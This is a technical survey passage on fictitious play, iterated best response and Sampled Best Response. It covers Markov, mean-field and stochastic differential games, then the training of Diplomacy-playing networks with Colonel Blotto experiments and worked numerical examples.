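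With 300 seconds of computing time, the method that visits every state did better than sampling in six-card Leduc hold'em but learned more slowly in a version with 60 cards. The difference was largest in a game based on the last betting round of Texas hold'em. This game has about 10 million states but only about 4,000 situations that a player can tell apart. In one version of it, fictitious self-play reached a NashConv of 0.11 after 30 seconds, while the method that visits every state was still above 0.26 after 300. All of these games were two-player zero-sum, and the learning used tables. Heinrich and Silver added neural networks in 2016.

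### When play returns to the same state

In a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, play can return to the same state many times, whereas play in a game tree never returns to an earlier decision point. Players discount future rewards by γ, as in policy iteration. The simplest solutions are stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. Fink proved in 1964 that every Markov game with finitely many players, states and actions has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies.

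The averaging formula does not carry over, because a state no longer reveals which of the player's own moves led to it. How often a policy visits a state can also depend on what the other players do. FP methods for Markov games therefore usually run a separate FP in each state. They treat the state as a one-shot game, the **stage game**, in which player $i$'s payoff for a joint action $a$ is

$$Q_i(s,a)=r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i(s').$$

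Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that $s'$ comes next, and $V_i(s')$ is an estimate of what player $i$ will earn from there. Single-agent policy iteration would compute these values exactly for the current policies, find better responses, and repeat. With several players, one player's values can change completely when another player changes policy.

*Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) gives an example with two states and a discount factor of γ = ¾. Player 1 moves in state 1 and player 2 moves in state 2. The player to move can keep the turn or send it to the other player.

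| Move | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Keeping forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)=4$ to the player who has the turn. The value of always sending depends on the other player's policy, which causes one-at-a-time IBR to cycle.

| Player updating | Other player's policy | Value of keeping | Value of sending | New policy |
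|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | 4 | 9 | Send |
| 2 | Send | 4 | 5.14 | Send |
| 1 | Send | 4 | 0 | Keep |
| 2 | Keep | 4 | 0 | Keep |

After the fourth update, player 1 wants to send again. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. The randomization is surprising because the game has no hidden information or simultaneous moves, so bluffing has no purpose.

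Another difficulty arises when a stage game has several equilibria with different values. Suppose the two drivers first come to a fork, where they can agree to take a detour worth 0.7 to each or enter the narrow road. Entering is better if they will then coordinate on one side of the road, which is worth 1 to each, but worse if they will toss coins, which is worth ½. If the program switches between coordinating and tossing coins from one iteration to the next, the right decision at the fork changes too.

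Two-player zero-sum games avoid this because all equilibria of a stage game have the same value. If the estimates $V$ are wrong by at most $d$, the stage game's value is wrong by at most $\gamma d$. Value iteration repeatedly replaces each estimate with the value of its stage game, so the errors shrink to zero. Lloyd Shapley introduced this method and stochastic games in 1953.

### Correct values that do not determine the policy

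In other Markov games, even exact action values may not be enough to find an equilibrium policy. For example, if player 2 in the keep-or-send game earns ¼ instead of 0 both when player 1 keeps and when player 2 sends, the equilibrium values $Q$ stay the same.

| Move | Value to player 1 | Value to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 4 | 4 |
| Player 1 sends | 4 | 6 |
| Player 2 keeps | 7 | 4 |
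| Player 2 sends | 3 | 4 |

But player 1 sends with probability 2/3 in the original game and 1/2 in the new one. The table shows only that each player is indifferent between their own two moves, which is consistent with any probabilities. At equilibrium, player 1's probability has to make player 2 indifferent, so it depends on player 2's rewards.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every two-state game of this kind has such a counterpart. A method that learns action values and derives its policy from them alone therefore cannot find stationary equilibria in all Markov games. The state values do differ between the two games, since state 1 is worth 16/3 to player 2 in the original and 5 in the new one. Zinkevich and colleagues mention storing both state values and action values as a possible solution. The theorem does not apply to FP, because FP outputs an average of past play rather than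 a policy derived from the values, but FP still needs its own proof of convergence.

Value iteration often settles into a repeating sequence of policies in these games. It works backwards from the end of a game, so the players must follow the sequence in reverse. If they do so in step with a shared clock, no player gains by deviating. Zinkevich and colleagues call this a cyclic equilibrium. They tried eight versions of value iteration on random two-player games with ten states and three actions each. In 26 per cent of the games, none of the versions found a stationary equilibrium, but one version found a cyclic equilibrium in about 99 per cent. These cycles can be too long to be useful. In a two-state game that Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2006) presented in a talk, the cycle has four policies when the discount factor γ is 2/3 but 693,149 when γ is 0.999999.

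### Updating values more slowly

The usual solution is to update the values more slowly than the policies. Each stage game then stays nearly the same for long enough that FP can approach its equilibrium, and the slow changes in the values resemble value iteration. Two groups, one led by Leslie and the other by Sayin, developed this method for two-player zero-sum games in 2020.

For example, when a program updates a state for the $n$th time, it can move the average policy there by a fraction $1/n$ towards the latest best response, and the value by a fraction of about $1/(n\log n)$ towards its new estimate. These step sizes satisfy the theory, but convergence can be extremely slow. The value steps add up to about $\log\log n$, so going from a million updates to a trillion adds only 0.69 to their sum. With γ = 0.9, the error bound from the contraction argument then shrinks by only about 7 per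 cent, even if the policies are always in equilibrium. The conditions in Park and colleagues' work on networked games also allow faster schedules, such as $n^{-0.6}$ for policies and $1/n$ for values, which give recent responses more weight.

| Markov game | Procedure | What the theorem requires of the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Identical-interest | FP in each state | Values may move as fast as policies |
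| Two-player zero-sum | FP in each state | Values move more slowly |
| Zero-sum and pairwise, one central player controls the transitions | FP in each state | Values move more slowly |
| Potential | IBR, one player at a time | Each response is a complete policy |

The first three results also require the program to keep updating every state. To ensure this, Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics in Identical Interest and Zero Sum Stochastic Games*, either update all states in every round or assume that the game is ergodic, meaning that after some fixed number of steps play can be in any state, whatever the players do. Their method also assumes that players see each other's actions and know the transition probabilities, although the paper describes how players could estimate those probabilities by occasionally moving at random.

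Identical interests make the slow updates unnecessary. In each state, every player is trying to raise the expected shared payoff, so it can fall only when simultaneous changes interfere with each other. This effect shrinks like $1/n^2$, as in the proof for one-shot potential games. The values rise with the payoffs and eventually converge, and the policies then approach the set of stationary Nash equilibria. This holds even when there are several equilibrium values, but the players are not guaranteed to reach the best one. Baudin and Laraki give no rate of convergence and knew of none even for one-shot identical-interest games. Later work on those one-shot games found the exponentially slow examples described earlier.

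For zero-sum games, Baudin and Laraki show in continuous time that if the values keep moving at a fixed small fraction α of the policies' speed, the policies approach an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε proportional to α. Their program therefore runs with one value of α for a number of rounds that can be computed in advance, halves α, and repeats.

### Potentials in Markov games

In a Markov potential game, when one player changes policy alone, the change in that player's long-run reward equals the change in a single function of all players' policies, called the potential. The other players' fixed policies are then part of the environment, so the player can find a best response by solving an ordinary single-agent problem. If players update one at a time, and only when they would gain more than ε, each update raises the potential by more than ε, so they reach an ε-Nash equilibrium after a bounded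 number of updates, as in one-shot potential games.

A game with many states may lack an exact potential even if every state is a congestion game, because an action also affects which states the other players will face. Baudin and Laraki cite a 2020 result by Holler that in games with an exact potential, each player either has no influence on the transitions or has the same payoff, up to a constant, as the other influential players. They prove that FP converges when all players belong to the second group, even if the players start with different value estimates.

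The procedures can also work with approximate best responses. In *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, Anand and Karmarkar (2026) study a coordinator and $n$ identical agents, such as robots, who share one reward. The coordinator can observe only $k$ of the agents at a time. The coordinator and the agents take turns learning approximate best responses, and with high probability they reach an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε on the order of $1/\sqrt{k}$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving ε takes about four times as many observed agents. The equilibrium is among policies limited to these observations, so the team may earn less reward than a fully informed team could.

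Policy gradient, which improves all players' policies in small steps, is an alternative to computing best responses. Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026) prove in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* that, with exact gradients, it reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium of a potential game in $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ iterations. Their result also covers goals that are not sums of rewards, such as exploring widely or imitating an expert.

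### Why stationary equilibria are hard to compute

In a one-shot game, players with low regret approach a CCE whatever the rewards, but this does not extend to stationary policies in Markov games. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved in 2022 that finding even an approximate stationary CCE is PPAD-hard, including in games where two players take turns. Only one player acts in each state of such a game, so there are no simultaneous actions to correlate, and a stationary CCE is also a stationary Nash equilibrium.

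Park and colleagues show that the problem remains hard in most zero-sum polymatrix games once they have states. Their proof adds a third player who has no choices and whose reward brings the total to zero, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's "fictitious player". Adding such a player to the one-shot road game destroyed its pairwise structure, but the structure remains when players take turns, because each reward then depends on only one player's choice.

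The exception is a star-shaped network, in which each outer player interacts only with one central player, as when an attacker faces many separate defenders. The outer players then act like a single opponent of the central player, so each stage game again has a unique value. Park and colleagues prove that FP converges to a stationary Nash equilibrium on such a network with at least two outer players, provided that play keeps returning to every state. Only the central player may influence the transitions. A change of state affects everyone's future rewards, so an outer player who influenced the transitions would also affect the other outer players.

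Letting policies depend on the time step avoids the hardness result. In a game with a fixed number of steps, a program can solve the stage games of the last step first and work backward to the start. It computes each value only once, so it can choose any equilibrium of a stage game and keep it. Park and colleagues show that this finds an approximate Nash equilibrium efficiently in zero-sum polymatrix games with states, if the transitions also fit the pairwise structure. An endless discounted game can be cut off after enough steps. With γ = ½, everything after the tenth step accounts for at most a thousandth of the largest possible total reward.

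*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) gives a method that avoids solving each stage game separately. In each iteration, all players update their policies for every state and time step at once, using an entropy bonus and a forecast of the next payoffs. The latest policies, not just their average, form an ε-Nash equilibrium after about $N^2H^3\log A/\varepsilon$ iterations, where $N$ is the number of players, $H$ the number of steps and $A$ the number of actions. Players therefore don't need to store an average, but each must know the full model and see the others' current policies. The method is not fictitious play, and its guarantee does not apply to the latest response in a fictitious play run.

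### Very many similar players

When the players are numerous, identical and anonymous, the game can instead be simplified to a **mean-field game**. The population is so large that no individual affects it, and a player's reward depends on the others only through how many of them are in each state. FP alternates between finding a best response to the average population distribution so far and adding the distribution produced by that response to the average. At each state, the average policy weights each past policy by how often that policy visits the state, as in a game tree.

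Perrin, Perolat and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* that fictitious play converges if the game is monotone. Roughly, a game is monotone if a state becomes less attractive as more players move there. They measure exploitability, which here is the gain φ to one player who switches to a best response while the population stays the same.

The proof resembles the one for zero-sum polymatrix games. Let $m$ list how often the population takes each action in each state at each step, and let $R(m)$ list the corresponding rewards. If $b$ contains the frequencies of a best response, then $\varphi=(b-m)\cdot R(m)$. With time measured as $s=\log t$, continuous-time FP follows $dm/ds=b-m$, so

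$$\frac{d\varphi}{ds}=\frac{dm}{ds}\cdot\frac{dR}{ds}-\varphi\;\le\;-\varphi.$$

The first term is at most zero because rewards fall where the population grows. Exploitability therefore shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$.

If a large crowd replaces the three drivers, and road A costs $1+4p$ and road B costs $6-4p$ when a share $p$ of the crowd takes A, the game is monotone and FP's average approaches $p=5/8$. If each driver then independently takes road A with this probability, almost exactly five eighths of the crowd will take it, which is the traffic the average policy was computed for. Three drivers could produce the intended traffic only on average.

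The $1/t$ rate is again a result for continuous time. Perrin and colleagues conjecture a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ for separate rounds, by analogy with one-shot games. The analogy now supports the conjecture less well, because FP has since been found to converge more slowly than $t^{-1/2}$ in some two-player zero-sum games. In their experiments, FP converged faster than they conjectured. In one test, players chose where to sit on a beach with 100 positions, aiming to be close to a bar but away from the crowd. Exploitability fell at about $1/t$ with exactly computed best responses and more slowly with Q-learning.

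Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Beyond Nominal Equilibria* (2026) extends the continuous-time $1/t$ result to several populations of risk-averse players under a weaker monotonicity condition. *Learning controls in mean field games* (2026) obtains bounds that do not depend on the length of the game, which is a step toward studying games without a final time.

### A moderate number of different players in continuous time

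Mean-field methods do not suit a game with, say, 20 different banks, each with its own costs. **Stochastic differential games** model such situations with players who adjust their actions in continuous time while random shocks also move the state. Han, Hu and Long (2020), in *Convergence of Deep Fictitious Play for Stochastic Differential Games*, target games with roughly 5 to 100 players. In each round, every player uses neural networks to solve a single-agent problem against the others' strategies from the previous round. Although the method is called "deep fictitious play", it is IBR, because players respond to the latest strategies rather than to an average.

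Simultaneous IBR can still converge here, because actions vary continuously and best responses need not jump. If any change in the others' strategies changes the best responses by at most half as much, the distance to equilibrium at least halves every round and falls below a thousandth of its starting value after ten rounds. Han and colleagues prove convergence when the game is short, other technical conditions hold, and the players solve their single-agent problems exactly. If the players solve them numerically, enough rounds and sufficiently fine time steps still give an ε-Nash equilibrium. In their experiments, simultaneous IBR also converged in some games that do not meet these conditions.

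*Convergence of fictitious play for fully coupled FBSDEs in finite-player stochastic differential games* (2026) proves that the squared error after $m$ rounds is at most $CK^m$ for some $K<1$, under either of two sets of assumptions. This convergence is far faster than any rate for averaging in finite games, but the result requires smooth problems in which players have limited influence on one another. Diplomacy is not smooth in this way, since changing a single order can decide whether a move succeeds.

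## Approximating a best response that cannot be computed

IBR and FP both need best responses, which are infeasible to compute exactly in Diplomacy. Each player has roughly four million options on a typical movement turn, and finding the best one would require comparing them all against everything the other six players might do on this and every later turn. Anthony and colleagues instead use **Sampled Best Response** (SBR), which scores a few actions against a few samples of what the opponents might do.

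### How SBR chooses an action

SBR takes three inputs. A value network $v$ estimates a player's final score from a position. The **base policy** $\pi^b$ is the policy to respond to, and the **candidate policy** $\pi^c$ supplies the actions to consider. To choose an action for player $i$ in state $s$, a program does the following:

1. Draw $B$ profiles of opponents' actions, $b_1,\dots,b_B$, from the base policy.
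2. Draw $C$ candidate actions, $c_1,\dots,c_C$, from the candidate policy.
3. Work out the position $T(s,(c_j,b_k))$ that would follow from each candidate and each profile, and average the network's estimates for each candidate:

$$\hat Q(c_j)=\frac1B\sum_{k=1}^{B} v\big(T(s,(c_j,b_k))\big).$$

4. Return the candidate with the highest average.

Suppose France is choosing orders for a unit next to Belgium, and the program draws three candidate orders and two profiles. Germany holds in one profile and moves to Belgium in the other. The scores below are invented. For comparison, an equal split among seven players would give each about 0.14.

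| France's candidate | Germany holds | Germany moves to Belgium | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to Belgium | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.150 |
| Support Germany's move to Belgium | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| Hold | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.160 |

SBR returns the support order. If it had sampled only the profile in which Germany holds, it would have returned the move to Belgium instead.

When training on Diplomacy, Anthony and colleagues use two profiles and 16 candidates, so the network evaluates 32 positions for each player. They draw each profile for all seven players at once and reuse it to compute every player's response, replacing that player's own orders with each candidate.

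$B$ and $C$ control how close SBR comes to a true best response. With one candidate, SBR plays the candidate policy. As $B$ and $C$ grow, it approaches the best action for a single turn, provided the candidate policy gives every action some probability.

### Why every candidate faces the same opponents

A position's value often depends more on what the other players do than on the player's own orders. Suppose the others either attack France or leave it alone, with equal probability. A good order for France scores 0.30 if they leave it alone and 0.10 if they attack, while a slightly worse order scores 0.27 and 0.07. The good order is better by 0.03 in both cases, so comparing the two against one shared profile is enough to identify it. If SBR drew a separate profile for each order, then a quarter of the time only the good order would face the attack, and SBR would return the worse one.

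Statisticians call this technique common random numbers. It works because the variance of a difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y),$$

which is small when the two scores rise and fall together. In the Belgium example, the scores of moving and supporting go in opposite directions, so sharing the profiles makes that particular comparison noisier. Sharing also saves computation, since the program draws $B$ profiles rather than $B$ for every candidate.

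### What each approximation can miss

SBR makes three approximations. It considers changing the action for one turn only, compares only a few candidate actions, and replaces the opponents' policies with a few samples from them.

Sampled Best Response (SBR) optimizes only the current turn. It scores each candidate action as if everyone, including the responding player, will follow the base policy from the next turn on. If the values were exact and every action were a candidate, this would be one improvement step of single-agent policy iteration, which usually does not produce a best response. SBR can miss a plan whose first move is good only if the player follows it with another move that the base policy is unlikely to make. In Diplomacy, an example is pulling a fleet back now to land an army behind the enemy next year.

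The values are also inexact, and choosing the highest score favours positions that the network overrates. Anthony and colleagues applied SBR to networks that had learned from human games, and the resulting player lost to every agent they tried except the imitation network it was meant to improve. They suspect the value network was at fault, because it had learned to evaluate games between humans and may have misjudged games between networks.

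When SBR draws 16 candidates, an action that the candidate policy plays 1 per cent of the time has about a 15 per cent chance of being among them, and an action it plays 0.1 per cent of the time has a 1.6 per cent chance. A training loop that imitates SBR's choices may therefore never discover a good action that its candidate policy rarely plays. Drawing more candidates helps slowly. Even with perfect scoring, the best of 16 lies on average at the top 6 per cent of what the candidate policy would play, and the best of 64 at the top 1.5 per cent.

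*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) addresses this problem in a related search method. Drawing orders uniformly at random almost never produces a useful action, because few combinations of orders make sense. The method instead starts from good candidates, picks a random place on the map and changes the orders of the player's units next to it. Orders for neighbouring units usually have to fit together, so changing them as a group is more likely to produce a sensible action. The method generates a large pool of these variations and adds to its candidates the one that does best against the other players' current policies.

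A sample of only two opponent profiles will usually miss a dangerous reply that the opponents play five per cent of the time. It can also rule out a safe choice. If Germany holds with probability 0.58, France's best order in the example is to hold, worth 0.160, against 0.158 for moving and 0.155 for supporting. SBR with two profiles never returns hold, because moving scores best if Germany holds in both profiles and supporting scores best otherwise. Holding can score best only in a sample of at least seven profiles.

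The mistake matters little here because all three orders have nearly the same value. SBR's choices are worth 0.156 on average, only 0.004 less than the best order. The error in the estimates is much larger. The winning candidate's score averages about 0.205, because a candidate tends to win when the sample happens to favor it.

### Testing SBR on Colonel Blotto

Anthony and colleagues compared SBR with exact best responses in Colonel Blotto, a game small enough that both can be computed. Each of $n$ players secretly divides $c$ coins among $f$ fields. The player with the most coins on a field wins it, and if players tie for the most, the field is drawn. Whoever wins the most fields earns 1, or a share of it if several players tie for the lead, and the losers share a loss of 1. If all players tie, everyone gets 0. The game ends after this single move, so SBR can use exact rewards in place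 of a value network.

| Players | Coins | Fields | Actions per player | Joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 66 | 4,356 |
| 2 | 30 | 3 | 496 | 246,016 |
| 2 | 15 | 4 | 816 | 665,856 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 1,001 | 1,002,001 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 3,003 | 9,018,009 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 66 | 287,496 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 45 | 4,100,625 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 28 | 17,210,368 |

With exact best responses, FP's NashConv falls steadily in the smallest two-player game, while IBR stays fully exploitable in every iteration. This is because any fixed division of the coins loses to one that takes two coins from its largest pile and adds one to each of the others. For example, 5, 3, 2 beats 7, 2, 1 on two fields out of three. The curves for three players look similar. Choosing at random among best responses makes IBR less exploitable, but its NashConv still does not fall over time.

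Smooth best responses made FP approach equilibrium faster at first. With two or three players, smoothed FP levelled off well before ordinary FP got equally close to equilibrium. Less smoothing lowered the NashConv at which it levelled off. With τ = 0.01, the least smoothing tested, NashConv became unstable late in the three-player runs.

Anthony and colleagues then replaced the exact best response in fictitious play (FP) with SBR, but kept the exact averaging. SBR drew its opponent profiles from the average policy and its candidates uniformly from all actions. In the four larger two-player games, FP with SBR, using 10 profiles and 50 candidates, reached a NashConv of about 0.2 far sooner than exact FP.

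| Two-player game | Actions per player | How many times sooner SBR reached 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 coins, 3 fields | 496 | 1,203 |
| 15 coins, 4 fields | 816 | 1,421 |
| 10 coins, 5 fields | 1,001 | 2,400 |
| 10 coins, 6 fields | 3,003 | 2,834 |

In the largest of these games, SBR took one second to reach an accuracy that took exact FP more than three hours. Finding an exact response there can involve all nine million entries of the reward table, while SBR looks up 500. But SBR's errors eventually stop its NashConv from falling, and exact FP overtakes SBR.

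In games with more than two players, the experiments measured the distance to a CCE, summed over the players. SBR, using 10 profiles and 25 candidates, again led early. Exact FP caught up in the three-player game. In the five-player game it took more than 10,000 seconds to catch up, and in the four-player game it still had not done so after 25,000 seconds. Where exact FP did catch up, SBR had reached the same distance within a second.

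The number of profiles largely determines where FP with SBR levels off. With few profiles, it stops improving early, far from equilibrium, and two to four candidates work best. Anthony and colleagues suggest that taking the maximum of many crude estimates leads to larger errors, as in the Belgium example, where the winning score was too high. With many profiles, FP with SBR gets closer to equilibrium, and extra candidates help. With 64 profiles and 64 candidates, it came within 0.3 of a CCE in the two largest many-player games, while exact FP was still more than three times as far away after six hours.

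A further experiment was closer to how networks train. In each iteration, the new policy was the record of 1,000 SBR choices, and the opponent profiles came from a randomly chosen past iteration. This version levelled off much sooner, usually within 60 to 100 seconds, probably because each iteration used 1,000 samples instead of adding one to an average. More profiles still helped, but when there were few profiles, more candidates now usually helped too, unlike in the earlier result. This is possibly because 1,000 samples can represent a mixed policy only coarsely, and this error may matter more than errors in the scores. The program also has to store its past policies, which for a large game means saving checkpoints.

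**IBR with SBR.** The most surprising result was that, with two profiles and 16 candidates, the same version moved closer to a CCE even when it responded only to the latest policy. Exact IBR had made no progress. This sampled IBR usually ended further from a CCE than the version that drew on past iterations, but the distances were comparable. Drawing half the candidates from the initial policy and half from the latest was a safe choice for sampled IBR. When opponents came from past iterations, candidates from a random past policy worked best.

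### Why randomness in the response helps

Rock-paper-scissors shows how sampling can keep IBR from failing. Suppose both players choose rock with probability 0.36 and paper and scissors with probability 0.32 each, so NashConv is 0.08. The exact best response is to always choose paper, so after one round of exact IBR both players do this and NashConv rises to 2.

If SBR considers all three actions but draws a single opponent action, it plays paper when it draws rock, scissors when it draws paper, and rock when it draws scissors. It therefore plays paper with probability 0.36 and the others with 0.32 each, and NashConv stays at 0.08. In this example, sampled IBR does not get closer to the equilibrium, but it does not jump away from it either. With more profiles, the response would move towards always playing paper, so a very accurate SBR would be somewhat less protected against such a jump.

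Li and Tewari (2016) proved in *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent* that sampling past play can also remove regret. Before each round, their player tosses a coin for every past round and best-responds only to the rounds that come up heads. Regret per round then tends to zero in every finite game, whatever the other players do, and the method has no parameter like τ to tune.

Let $u^k(a)$ be what action $a$ would have earned in round $k$, and let $\sigma_k$ be 1 for heads and −1 for tails. The total for action $a$ over the sampled rounds is

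$$\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{t}u^k(a)+\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{t}\sigma_k u^k(a).$$

The left-hand sum is half the total that ordinary FP uses, and the right-hand sum is random noise. If rewards do not become negligible, the noise grows like $\sqrt t$, while each round changes the totals by a bounded amount. The chance that a given round changes the leading action therefore falls like $1/\sqrt t$. Regret builds up only through such changes, so total regret over $T$ rounds grows little faster than $\sqrt T$.

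This would stop the three drivers from always taking the same road. After 100 rounds of their synchronised run, the noise in a driver's comparison of the two roads has a standard deviation of about 19, while one more round changes the comparison by at most 5. Each driver tosses their own coins, so they would no longer all switch together. A player has to toss the coins again every round, because if they keep reusing the old tosses, opponents who adapt can make the regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The bound also grows with the square of the number of actions, so it is weak for games with many actions.

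The theorem does not cover SBR, which draws the same small number of profiles no matter how long the history is. The noise in Li and Tewari's method becomes small relative to the totals, but SBR's noise never does because it draws only two or ten profiles. SBR's leveling off in Blotto is therefore unsurprising.

Randomness can also reduce the number of iterations. In *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games*, Dziwoki and Horčík (2026) add a random number to each action's total before choosing the highest, another way to carry out stochastic FP. For two-player zero-sum games with at most $n$ actions per player, they prove that the expected number of iterations to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium grows only like $\log n/\varepsilon^2$. Any method that relies on exact best responses needs on the order of $\sqrt n$ iterations in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. In the Blotto game with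 3,003 actions, their proof implies at least a 50% chance of reaching a NashConv of 0.2 within about 3,600 iterations.

Choosing randomly among equally good replies can save iterations. Suppose two players each name a number from 1 to $n$, and the larger number wins. Every number above the opponent's is an equally good reply. A player who always picks the smallest winning number moves up by one each time, while a player who picks a winning number at random covers, on average, about half the remaining distance to $n$. For a related procedure that keeps all earlier replies, Dziwoki and Horčík prove a bound of $1+4\ln n$ expected iterations, which is about 29 when $n$ is 1,000.

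These results are measured in iterations, not computing time. Adding noise to every action's total requires listing all the actions, which is impossible in Diplomacy. In some games, a program can instead add noise to the rewards of individual moves or final positions. Adding noise also produced no speed-up in games with random rewards.

### How far the Blotto results carry over

Anthony and colleagues chose Blotto because it shares two difficulties with Diplomacy: the number of actions grows quickly, and players who move simultaneously have to randomise. But the games differ in ways that favour SBR in Blotto. Blotto's equilibria tend to use a large part of the action space, so 50 actions drawn uniformly will usually include some good ones. Most orders in Diplomacy are weak, so SBR depends on a candidate policy that already proposes sensible ones. Most attacks in Diplomacy also target a particular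 opponent, which is not easy to do in Blotto.

Blotto lasts one turn and has exact rewards, so the experiments test the effects of using few candidates and few profiles. They do not show how much SBR loses by planning only one turn ahead or relying on a value network.

### Training a best response instead

Reinforcement learning can find responses whose benefits take several turns to appear. The other players' policies stay fixed while one agent learns to maximize its reward against them. The agent learns a complete policy, so it can follow one unusual move with another.

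*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) compared such a learned response, combined with search, with an older poker method that looks one step ahead and then applies a hand-written estimate of the outcome. The paper tested both in two-player Texas hold'em with a restricted set of bets, against simple opponents for whom the exact answer is known. The figures are each response's winnings, summed over both seats, in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets).

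| Opponent | Exact best response | Learned response | One-step response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Playing well against the random player takes planning over several steps, and the one-step method missed about a third of the possible winnings. Against the player who always calls, the learned response missed almost as large a share, while the one-step method did well because its value estimate assumes an opponent who always calls. A one-step response with a suitable value estimate can therefore beat a response that plans further ahead but has not finished training.

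Training also takes a lot of computation. In Leduc hold'em, learning a response took 150 seconds, while an exact calculation for a policy stored in a table took 30 microseconds. Each experiment on chess and Go used 68 specialised chips for a day. In chess, the learner could beat an early version of an AlphaZero-style program but not versions trained for at least twice as long. Timbers and colleagues think it had nothing to learn from because it never won by chance. Its failure doesn't show that the later versions had no weaknesses, since learning can only give a lower bound on the possible gain.

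*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) tests both kinds of response in Diplomacy against six copies of a network that imitates human players. The one-turn response resembles SBR, but considers the network's most probable actions, usually five for each unit the player controls. It also plays a few turns ahead with the network's policy before estimating the value. This one-turn response scored 69 per cent. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, starting from a copy of the network, scored at least 54 per cent.

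The network played more randomly in the reinforcement learning test, which made it harder to exploit, so these scores do not show that the one-turn response is better. But they are no evidence that being able to plan ahead helped the trained agent. The one-turn response was also specialised. It scored only 11 per cent, less than an equal share, against six copies of a different agent that searches for an equilibrium on every turn.

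Training a response to that search agent was too slow, because the agent needs at least a minute per turn. A million turns of experience would take almost two years on one machine. Gray and colleagues instead trained a fast network to imitate the search agent and then trained a response to the imitation. That response provides little direct evidence about the original agent's weaknesses.

IBR and FP need a new response for every player in every iteration, so a 100-iteration run of seven-player Diplomacy would require 700 separate training runs. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) collect one set of games per iteration and train every player's response on it. In Leduc hold'em, this halves the number of training games from two million to one million over 100 iterations. Seven players could in principle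 share one set instead of seven, but the paper only tested games with two players or two teams.

Shared games show only what happens after actions that the current policies play, a problem much like SBR's shortage of candidates. The simplest version stopped improving in Leduc hold'em for this reason. Mixing in actions from the responses still in training brought its accuracy close to that of separate training, and training separately in every tenth iteration closed most of the remaining gap.

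Bighashdel and colleagues also prove a guarantee for two-player zero-sum games. If a fraction δ of play comes from exploration, rewards span a range $R$, and training finds responses within ε of the best, the result is an $(\varepsilon+2R\delta)$-Nash equilibrium. At the setting that worked best, δ = 0.5, the exploration term $2R\delta$ equals the range of rewards, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Also, no fixed set of games can ensure that training finds responses within ε of the best.

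## Training the policy and value networks

SBR finds a better action for one turn, but it requires a lot of computation. With two opponent profiles and 16 candidates, choosing orders for all seven players takes 224 value network evaluations. Best Response Policy Iteration (BRPI) therefore trains a network to imitate SBR's choices, so the network can produce similar orders directly. The next iteration applies SBR to the new network to try to improve on it again.

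AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, runs the same kind of loop with a tree search in place of SBR. That search needs players who take turns and choose from at most a few hundred actions each turn, so Anthony and colleagues could not apply it directly to Diplomacy.

### One iteration

An iteration starts with a policy network, which gives probabilities for a player's orders, and a value network, which predicts the player's final reward. It then has four steps:

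1. Choose the base policy, candidate policy and value network for SBR. Together they define the improved policy.
2. Play games in which all seven players choose their orders with SBR.
3. Train the policy network to predict the orders that SBR chose.
4. Train the value network to predict the rewards at the end of those games.

Each run of SBR returns a single action, but its samples differ between runs, so the policy network learns a distribution over actions. In the Belgium example, if Germany holds with probability 0.58 and all three French orders are candidates, SBR returns the move 34 per cent of the time and the support order otherwise. A network trained to imitate many such choices learns these probabilities, which preserves the randomness that helps sampled IBR.

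A win is worth 1. The agents cannot agree to a draw, so a stalemate could go on forever. After two years on the game's calendar, the program therefore ends each game with a 5 per cent probability each year. A game that nobody wins lasts a little over 20 years on average. When the program ends a game, each player receives their share of the supply centres that players control, such as 0.3 for 9 out of 30, which rewards survival even when a win is unlikely. In evaluation games the survivors split the reward equally instead, so the value network learns to predict a slightly different score from the one Anthony and colleagues report.

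The program trains the networks continuously across iterations. It stores 50,000 data points from recent games and uses each four times before discarding it. It saves a checkpoint after every 7.5 million steps of experience, and SBR can use that checkpoint from then on. The learning rate is $10^{-4}$, a thirtieth of the rate for the initial imitation of human games.

### Starting from human games

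Anthony and colleagues trained the initial networks to imitate people, using about 116,000 human games of Diplomacy. Players could talk to each other in most of these games, but the training sampled equally from games with and without talking. They used a player's orders only if that player finished with at least seven supply centres, which filters out much of the weak play. In held-out no-press games, where players cannot talk, the network correctly predicted 62 per cent of individual orders and 31 per cent of complete turns.

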